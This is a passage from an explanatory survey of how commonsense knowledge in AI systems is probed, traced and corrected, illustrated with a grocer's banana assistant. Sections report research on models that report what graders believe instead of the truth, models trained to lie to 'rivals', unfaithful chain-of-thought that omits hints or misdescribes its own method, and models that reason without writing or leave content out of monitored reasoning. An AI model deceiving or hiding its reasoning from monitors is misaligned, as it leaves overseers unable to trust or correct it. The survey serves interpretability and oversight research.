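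They tested the method on stories from a text adventure game, asking which of two states an object was in at the end. The descriptions were right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is similar to the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

Later systems train the describing model for the task. For *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt used activations paired with questions and answers about them to train a model to answer such questions from the activations alone. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained on more kinds of task in *Activation Oracles* (2025). In one of their tests, the oracle had to name a secret word from the activations of models that other researchers had trained to hint at the word without saying it. On four such tests, their best oracles matched or beat other methods that use the model's internal states, and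 on three of them they matched or beat every method, including those that rely only on questioning the model. The oracles could also recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in the input.

This is the most convenient method for the engineer, since she can ask "Does the model think this banana is safe to eat?" in English. But the answer comes from a second language model, which has its own knowledge of bananas. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that a describing model could do well on earlier benchmarks without access to the activations, and that its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. Common sense is a poor test of this method because both models have already learned facts such as that bananas are yellow. It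 is better to test with secret words or newly added facts, which the describing model can't already know.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Whichever method she uses, the engineer can only confirm its readings on facts that she can check herself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argued that this limit is a serious one. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. Their argument runs like this:

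1. The system contains a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given plan. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the picture.
2. The developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"
3. They can only train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer.
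4. A reporter could do well by translating the predictor's internal states into human terms. It could also do well by working out what a person would believe after watching the video.
5. On the training cases the translator and the simulator of human beliefs give identical answers, so nothing in the data favours the translator.
6. They differ when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases for which the developers wanted a reporter.

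If people mislabel some of the training cases, matters get worse, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes and so fits the data better.

Most common sense is easy to check, but it includes popular errors. For example, many people think that bananas grow on trees, but the banana plant is a giant herb without a woody trunk. A probe for truth and a probe for popular belief would give the same result for "bananas are yellow" but different results for "bananas grow on trees". Bao and colleagues write that their own probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, since language models learn by imitating human text.

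One reply is to get better labels. A trusted person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video truthfully, which would expose a reporter that copies what an ordinary viewer believes. Christiano and colleagues answer that the reporter could simulate a very careful viewer who considers every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. They also consider having AI assistants teach people the missing physics, but object that explaining something to people may take far more computation than learning to predict it.

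Other replies try to make training prefer the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal states as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary without being more honest. Burns and colleagues' demand for consistency doesn't distinguish a translator from a simulator either, because a simulated person's opinions can also be consistent, as Alice's were.

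Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people or programs that grade the answers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor one system over another when they perform equally well. Then training may produce a system that reports what the graders would believe. If the graders make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will report what the graders would believe.

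The first result shows only what may happen. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of one way it could fail. They also admit that translation might be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn, because the predictor already understands the scene. The theorem covers methods that judge a system only by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback during training, which could distinguish between systems that behave alike, provided that those methods don't have the same flaw.

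### Models trained to answer wrongly

To measure how often a probe goes wrong in this way, researchers need models that have the right answer but give a wrong one, so they train models to do that. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models from eight existing ones and 12 sets of questions. Each model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". When an addition problem came with the name "Bob", for example, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

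They trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and tested them on Bob's. Probes that had learned to predict the model's answers would have repeated Bob's errors, but these mostly didn't. On a scale where 0% means a probe matches Bob's answers and 100% means it matches the truth, the best method scored 89%. When the training questions were also easier than the test questions, it scored 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, and contrast-consistent search scored 54%.

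Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, got the opposite result from a similar design. Jayabahu told a model in the prompt that a flag was set to 0 or 1, and used rewards to train it to report the flag truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies and tested on conversations with rivals had an AUROC of 0.006 in the final layer of Gemma-2-9B. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model should give, which always matched the flag with an ally and was always the opposite with a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

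The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. In a real case nobody would have those labels, because getting them requires knowing when the model is lying and what the truth is. The task was also very easy, since the flag's value was in the prompt and the probe may have only read a copy of it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mallen and colleagues found that probes were most reliable in the middle layers and less predictable in later ones. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes scored perfectly in some earlier layers and reversed only towards the end, where the network computes its answer. An engineer who suspects her assistant tells customers what they want to hear would therefore do better to probe the middle layers.

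That is a rule of thumb and doesn't remove the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. Jayabahu gives a clear example in Llama-3.1-8B, where two probes each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The cases that people could check gave no way to tell the two probes apart.

### Whether there are separate beliefs to find

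These methods assume that a network has something like a belief about each statement. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that it might not. They wrote that everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate items. A person can gain or lose one belief and keep the others, and can act on one while another plays no part. Someone who believes both that bananas are cheap and that they are healthy may buy a bunch only because they are cheap.

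"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" describes a small network, with 16 input units, four middle units and one output, trained to answer yes or no to 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur". The network learned them all, but no unit or connection stored only one proposition. A second network, trained on the same 16 propositions and one more, had different connection strengths throughout, so no added part held the new proposition.

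A neural network can store several propositions in the same connections rather than storing each one separately. For example, a network with two connections might take inputs a and b and answer "yes" when 2a − b is above zero. A proposition coded as (1, 0) scores 2 and another coded as (1, 1) scores 1, so the network accepts both. Changing the first connection's weight from 2 to −2 makes it reject both, because that connection contributes to both answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like their network, then people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

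Andy Clark replied that they had looked at the wrong level, because individual connections may mean nothing even when the patterns of activity they produce fall into meaningful groups. Daniel Dennett's view of belief suggests another answer. For Dennett, a system has a belief if we can reliably predict what the system does by attributing that belief to it, and the belief needn't match any one part inside.

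Truth probes give some support to Clark's reply. A probe reads the model's internal state after the model has processed a statement, so a model could store all its facts in the same parameters and still produce a separate, readable signal of whether each is true. Evidence on storage is mixed. Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that are more separate than anything in the 1990 network. But each set serves mainly one question format, so the model has several sets for a fact that, in everyday psychology, would be a single belief.

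In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers calls for methods that describe a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a banana is ripe or wanting to recommend it. Ideally, these methods would produce a "thought log" that lists all the relevant attitudes as they change over time. Existing methods can produce only parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions, and a probe covers only the propositions that its builder chose.

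Even with a complete log, we would need some way to test whether its entries count as beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). An internal state that counts as a belief should be accurate where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree.

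Truth directions do well on accuracy. The results on negation show coherence in larger models and in middle layers. The probe that worked for every kind of truth in Llama 3.3 is evidence of some uniformity, though the failures on paraphrases and counting are evidence against it. Use is harder to establish, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Bao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing activations along a truth direction affected the model's output, but they did not run such a test on their own probes. If a probe rates "green bananas are unripe" as true, the engineer learns that the information is available inside the assistant, but not whether the assistant uses it when a customer asks.

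## Tracing an answer to the knowledge that produced it

Suppose the grocer's assistant tells a customer to throw away a green banana, and the engineer wants to know which piece of knowledge led to that advice. The case for explicit knowledge bases is strongest here, because an inference engine can record every statement it uses.

### Derivations as explanations

Suppose the assistant runs on a small knowledge base that includes these statements (they and their sources are invented):

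| Label | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Banana12 is a banana | Till record |
| B | Banana12 is green | Customer's message |
| C | Bananas are food | Imported list of categories |
| D | Green food is mouldy | Contributor 17, while editing the entry on bread |
| E | Mouldy food has spoiled | Food-safety leaflet |
| F | Customers should throw away spoiled food | Shop policy |

The inference engine derives the advice in four steps:

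1. Banana12 is food (from A and C).
2. Banana12 is mouldy (from step 1, B and D).
3. Banana12 has spoiled (from step 2 and E).
4. The customer should throw Banana12 away (from step 3 and F).

The engineer reads backwards from step 4 until she reaches D, a statement she disputes. D is a fair rule for bread, but somebody entered it for all food. To check that D was responsible, she can run the engine again without it and see whether the advice disappears.

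Lenat and Marcus (2023) make this kind of record a central argument for explicit knowledge in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. He and Lenat want users to be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until they reach basic facts, each with a known source. They write that Cyc keeps a complete record of its steps and of where each fact and rule came from, and can turn the record into stilted but readable English.

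Lenat and Marcus give the example of asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The engine assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines "a daughter is a child" with "people love their children" to get "people love their daughters". About half a dozen steps later it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. Because such rules hold only by default, Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument and not a proof.

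Such a record is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the engine reached its answer by these steps. It may still be hard to use. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and at ten seconds a step the engineer would need about 17 minutes to read one. The exceptions also add up. If an argument rests on 100 rules that each hold 99% of the time, and the exceptions are independent, then all of them hold together only

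0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the time, although no single rule looks suspicious. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of this kind can lead to errors.

A record of what the engine used also doesn't show what knowledge it lacked. Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and usually gives priority to the more specific ones. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria does too. A rule that green bananas are unripe would likewise have overridden the general rule about green food, but nobody had entered it. The four steps don't show that the rule is missing, and the engineer notices only because she knows about bananas.

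The record also begins only once the question is in logical form. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc handles English less well than chatbots do, so a practical assistant might use a language model to translate the customer's question into logic. When Cyc's developers had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, it represented the date as the thing that did the touching. An engine given such a translation can make every inference correctly and still answer a different question from the one the customer asked.

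Lenat and Marcus also suggest that Cyc could supply explanations for answers from other sources. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc received statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases and searched for causal chains that could explain them. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early-onset osteoporosis. The chain also implied slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look for in the patients' data. A chain like this is good evidence that an answer is right, but it doesn't explain how another system reached it.

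### Neural networks that consult a knowledge base

Many systems let a neural network look up triples in a knowledge base when answering a question, and then display those triples. How much the triples explain the answer depends on how the program uses them.

In a simple case, the entries a program retrieves from an explicit knowledge base fully explain its answer. *Revisiting the Prepositional-Phrase Attachment Problem Using Explicit Commonsense Knowledge* (Xin, Lieberman and Chin, 2021) describes a program that helps a parser decide whether "with one string" belongs to "playing" or to "guitar" in sentences like "John is playing the guitar with one string". The program finds (guitar, HasA, strings) in ConceptNet with a weight of 2.83 and nothing that links strings to playing, so it chooses "guitar", and anyone can repeat the lookup to see why.

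ConceptNet often had no entry for either pair of words, so Xin and colleagues added a neural network that predicts a relation and a score for any pair. It also chose the guitar, but its best relation between "string" and "guitar" was UsedFor, and between "string" and "play" it was ObstructedBy. The scores differed by only 0.012. The decision was right and the stated reason made little sense. On 48 test items the program got 22 right, or 45.8%, compared with an average of 39.2% for guessing. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in five.

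Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether larger systems use their triples as people would. Their models answered multiple-choice questions with the help of ConceptNet. For each possible answer, the model computes one vector from the text and another from the ConceptNet triples that connect the words in it, and a classifier combines the two:

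score(question, answer) = classifier(text vector, graph vector)

The model gives each path of triples an attention weight to compute the graph vector. The path with the highest weight serves as the explanation.

The team trained each model with the real ConceptNet, froze its parameters, and then tampered with every triple. Some changes were simple, such as swapping relations between triples at random. For the most elaborate, they trained a program to replace relations so that the triples became as implausible as possible while the model kept answering correctly. These are the accuracies of one of the two models on two tests:

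| ConceptNet during the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | 66.8% |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.2% | 67.3% |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| Model built without ConceptNet | 53.4% | 62.0% |

On OpenBookQA, the content of the triples made almost no difference. The model kept all of its advantage over the version without ConceptNet when only ten triples were left, and more than half when the graph vector was all zeros. Most of the gain from ConceptNet therefore didn't come from using the relevant facts during the test.

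On CommonsenseQA, however, the simple changes eliminated the 3.5 points that ConceptNet had added, so the triples did contribute something. The trained program's changes preserved about half of the gain, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program was rewarded for finding changes that did little harm to the model's accuracy.

Suppose the model answers "yellow" and displays (banana, HasProperty, yellow) as its explanation. The engineer changes the triple to (banana, NotDesires, yellow), and the model still answers "yellow". The classifier may have relied on the text vector and ignored the graph, or it may have used only the fact that some triple connects the two words. Either way, the answer did not depend on the HasProperty relation, although the display suggests that it did.

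People didn't find the displayed paths very convincing either. Raman and colleagues sampled 30 questions that the other model had answered correctly and asked three people to judge its top paths. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original ConceptNet scored about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the exact scores are unreliable. Both models were also small and built on BERT, and a newer system may use its triples better. The engineer can test this by tampering with the newer system's triples in the same way.

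Other systems write their explanations in English. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outside knowledge improves such explanations. It compared programs that read two sentences, decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second, and explain the decision. The usual automatic score, BLEU, measures how closely an explanation's wording matches one written by a person. A basic system scored 19.7. Adding word vectors built with ConceptNet raised this to 20.1, while adding phrases from COMET, a language model trained to complete ConceptNet triples, lowered it to 18.8. Systems built on larger language models scored much higher, up to 29.0.

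The team then asked 290 crowd workers to rate explanations for 100 sentence pairs, some generated by seven of the systems and some written by humans. Even the largest gaps in the automatic scores, more than three points of accuracy and ten points of BLEU, did not correspond to a significant difference in any human rating. Workers did rate one combined system's explanations as correct significantly more often than those of two simpler systems, but the combined system didn't have the best automatic scores. The human-written explanations ranked in the lower half on every question, which suggests they were a poor standard.

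Even a good rating would have meant only that an explanation was correct. In one example, the first sentence describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the second describes him performing a mime act while angry people glare. Every system answered that the sentences contradict each other. One system's explanation was that happy people are not angry people, and another's was that nobody can play the accordion and mime at once. Both reasons are sensible, but Schuff and colleagues did not test whether either one had produced the answer.

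### Written-out reasoning

Most leading language models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can look much like a derivation. For example, a model might write that the banana is green, that green bananas are unripe, and that this one therefore hasn't spoiled. The model processes this text as it continues, so the text can influence the answer. But no inference engine checks that the answer follows from the text, and the model can also use information that it never writes down.

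In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and having the model answer immediately. On algebra problems this often changed the answer, so the answer had depended on the missing steps. On OpenBookQA it rarely did, which suggests that the model could have answered those questions without most of the reasoning it wrote.

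Another test is to add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it in its explanation. Suppose a model answers that a green banana is unripe, but switches to "spoiled" when the researcher asks again and adds that a professor thinks the banana has spoiled. The remark very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Claude's unfaithful accounts were longer on average than its faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

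Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar failures in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models consistently answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened on 13% of the question pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The method catches only explanations that contradict each other, so the rates exclude cases where a model gives the same false reason every time.

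A model's written reasoning still helps people understand what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that such monitoring has proved effective at detecting misbehaviour. One reason, according to a Google DeepMind team in 2025, is that when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the text has to contain the working, so it is difficult to leave out an important step.

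That protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

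The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and put Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra solved too many of them for a precise estimate. Astra did especially well on tasks that require several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of lookups.

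OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing it out when their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes.

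Recent models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though AISI found that they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

For common sense, the change matters less than these figures suggest. A person can judge a green banana in about a second, and even the older models could answer such questions without writing out their reasoning. If the assistant writes that green food is usually mouldy before it gives its advice, the engineer has a good clue to what produced the advice, but she needs another method to confirm it.

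### Following an answer through the network

Researchers can look for the cause of an answer inside the network by changing some of its activations and seeing whether the answer changes. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that applied this method to common sense. It used pairs of sentences in which one word decides what a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but changing the last word to "available" makes "he" George.

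The team ran a language model on both sentences with the pronoun hidden and recorded how strongly it preferred the right name. They then copied one activation vector, for one word at one layer, from one sentence into the other, and measured the effect:

effect = preference before the swap / preference after the swap

For example, suppose the model gives Paul a probability of 0.6 and George 0.2, a ratio of 3. After the swap, it gives Paul 0.2 and George 0.4, a ratio of 0.5. The effect is 3/0.5, or 6, so the swapped vector carried information that the model was using. An effect of 1 would mean that the swap did not change the ratio.

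In the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, swaps at the deciding word had a large effect in the early layers, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps began to matter at layer 6 for the hidden pronoun, layer 7 for the rest of the sentence, and layer 9 for the two names. The information therefore seems to spread from the deciding word through the rest of the sentence before it reaches the names. When grammar alone determined the answer, as in "They tried to call George but he wasn't", the information took a more direct route to the pronoun. Swapping between sentences that ended in synonyms, such as "available" and "accessible", had no significant effect.

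ALBERT was a weak model by current standards. It got both sentences right in only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, compared with 51.0% for GPT-4 and 94.1% for people. Yamakoshi and colleagues couldn't study GPT-4 this way because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its activations. Their results show where information travelled in ALBERT, but not which piece of common sense was involved, such as that a person who is called may be unavailable.

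Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to identify the intermediate steps as well. In its best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might simply have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

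To find out, the researchers built a copy of the model in which millions of features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, replace many of its neurons. They ran the copy on the sentence and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the next ones:

contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin". It contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If "Dallas" contributes 0.5 directly and a feature for naming capitals contributes 1, the total is 4.5, and two thirds of it came through "Texas". The researchers removed the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand, and drew the rest as a diagram. In the diagram, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker connection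 ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both routes.

The diagram describes the copy, so the team tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a readable label because it shows that the model was using the intermediate step. The equivalent test for a knowledge base is to remove a rule and run the inference engine again.

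The same project showed that Claude can describe its own work incorrectly. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams captured only a small part of what the model did. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, and its features miss some of the model's activity. Understanding a diagram took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

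If the engineer traced the advice about the green banana, she might find that "green" and "food" activated a feature for mould. She could then suppress that feature to see whether the advice changed. This would give her something close to step 2 of the derivation, but not a source such as contributor 17, because the diagram covers only what the model did with one prompt, not which training texts led it to connect green food with mould.

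## Correcting a wrong fact and checking the correction

After the engineer traces the bad advice to its source, she has to change the store and check whether the change worked. To compare the three kinds of store, suppose each contains the same error, that bananas are blue.

### What to test

She can use the same procedure for all three. Before changing anything, she writes a set of questions and records the current answers. Then she makes the change and asks the same questions again.

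| What she tests | Example | Answer she wants |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | What colour is a ripe banana? | Yellow |
| Paraphrases | Is the peel of a ripe banana blue? | No |
| What follows from the fact | Which is the same colour as a ripe banana, a lemon or a blueberry? | A lemon |
| What should stay the same | What colour is a blueberry? What colour is an unripe banana? | Blue, green |

A language model that answered "yellow" to every question about fruit would pass the first test but fail the last. The correction also has to preserve the fact that unripe bananas are green, since bananas are yellow only by default.

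Researchers who edit language models use a similar list. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) test the edited fact, rephrased questions about it, and facts about similar subjects that should not change. They also check that the edited model still writes normal sentences, because a bad edit can leave it repeating one word. Changes that should follow in other facts, as in the third row, are called ripple effects.

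### Taking a statement out of a knowledge base

In a knowledge base, the engineer starts by deleting (banana, HasProperty, blue) and then looks for copies. The same claim may appear under "banana peel", under the Spanish word for banana, or, in Cyc, in another microtheory. A program can search every entry for the symbols it is given, but it will miss a copy stored under a symbol that nobody thought to try.

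Conclusions are harder to clean up. Many inference engines save what they derive so that they needn't derive it again, and a saved conclusion can outlive the statement it came from. Jon Doyle described a remedy in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The program labels each statement "in" (currently accepted) or "out", and records one or more justifications for it. A justification can list statements that must be in and others that must be out. A statement is in as long as at least one of its justifications holds. Here is an invented example:

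| Statement | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bananas are blue | (a contributor entered it) | |
| 2. Blue fruit stains clothes | (a contributor entered it) | |
| 3. Banana sap stains clothes | (from a laundry guide) | |
| 4. Bananas stain clothes | 1 and 2, or else 3 | |
| 5. Bananas match blueberries in colour | 1 | |
| 6. Bananas are yellow | | 1 |

By deleting statement 1, the engineer corrects statements 5 and 6 and confirms statement 4. Statement 5 goes out because it has lost its only support, and statement 6 comes in because it is a default that holds only when statement 1 is absent. Statement 4 stays in because the laundry guide still supports it.

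The program also has to prevent circular support. If a rule led from statement 5 back to statement 1, each would still justify the other after the deletion, and both would remain with no other support. Doyle's system therefore requires a chain of support that never returns to the statement it supports.

None of this settles what to delete when "bananas are blue" is itself a conclusion. Suppose the store contains:

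a. All fruit in aisle 3 is blue.

b. Bananas are in aisle 3.

c. Lemons are yellow.

Deleting "bananas are blue" achieves nothing here, because the engine will derive it again from a and b. One of those has to go. The classical theory of such choices comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and people call it AGM after their initials. To give up a belief, one finds the largest subsets of one's beliefs that do not imply it, which in this case are {a, c} and {b, c}. A selection rule picks the best of them. If it picks several, one keeps only what they have in common, so a tie here would leave just c. (AGM itself works with sets that contain all their own logical consequences, but the choice is the same.) Accepting a new belief p takes two steps, first giving up its negation and then adding p:

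K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is the set of beliefs, ÷ stands for giving one up and + for adding one together with what follows from it.

AGM sets conditions that any reasonable selection must meet, but they don't determine whether to remove a or b. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, cite the usual advice to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but note that no single theory of which beliefs those are is generally accepted. The engineer can settle the question by walking to aisle 3. The knowledge base gives her the list of candidates, and after the correction a program can print every saved statement whose label changed. The printout won't include conclusions the engine hasn't yet derived, so she still needs her test questions.

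### Moving a word in an embedding

A word embedding has no entry for her to delete. If "banana" lies too close to "blue", she has to move it. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* (2015). Their program takes a finished embedding and a list of word pairs that ought to be close, drawn from a resource such as WordNet, and minimises

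Σ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|²

Here q̂ᵢ is a word's original vector and qᵢ is its new one. The first sum keeps each new vector close to the original, and the second, taken over the listed pairs, pulls the vectors of linked words together. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. The program repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average of its original value and the current vectors of the words linked to it. About ten rounds are enough.

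In an invented example, banana and blue both start at (0, 3) and yellow at (3, 0). The engineer links banana to yellow and sets all the weights to 1, which moves banana to (1, 2) and yellow to (2, 1). The cosine of banana and yellow rises from 0 to 0.80, but that of banana and blue falls only from 1 to 0.89, so blue is still the closer colour. As an unwanted side effect, the cosine of yellow and blue rises from 0 to 0.45. A heavier link would bring banana closer to yellow than to blue, but it would also move yellow further towards blue.

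Counter-fitting, a 2016 method from Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues, can also push chosen pairs of words apart, which would help with "blue". Either way, the adjusted vectors don't record the triple's relation, HasProperty.

She could instead remove the unwanted information. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for gender in 2016. They found a direction g, of length 1, that separates words such as "he" and "she", and subtracted each neutral word's share of it:

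w′ = w − (w · g) g

After the repair, the word's projection onto the gender line is exactly zero, so by this measure the repair is perfect. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested it another way in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards men or women before the repair and used a program to sort the repaired vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. A classifier trained on some of the biased words also predicted the original bias of others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the repair. "Nurse" was no longer near "she", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

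The vector for "banana" could stay associated with blue in the same way. After the engineer removed the direction from blue to yellow, the vector would favour neither colour, but its neighbours might still include "sky" and "denim". She should therefore check a repair with a different measure from the one she used to make it.

### Rewriting a language model's parameters

Language models contain large weight matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. ROME, short for rank-one model editing, changes one of these matrices to replace one fact. It comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who treat the matrix as a lookup table. The input that represents the subject is the key, and the output, which carries information about the subject, is the value. To make bananas yellow, the program works in three steps:

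1. It finds the key k by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "banana" and averaging the matrix's inputs at that word.
2. It searches for a value v that would make the model complete "The colour of a banana is" with "yellow". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "A banana is a" as they were, so that the banana remains a fruit.
3. It changes the matrix W so that k produces v.

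The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the current value. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit changes the values for those keys.

As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. Let the key for banana be (1, 0) and the new value be (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the rows of the new matrix are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

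| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Banana (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Hammer (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Plantain (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works for the banana and doesn't affect the hammer. It also changes the plantain, whose key overlaps with the banana's, in proportion to that overlap. Some of this spillover is useful, since ripe plantains are also yellow, but the formula doesn't distinguish useful overlaps from unwanted ones.

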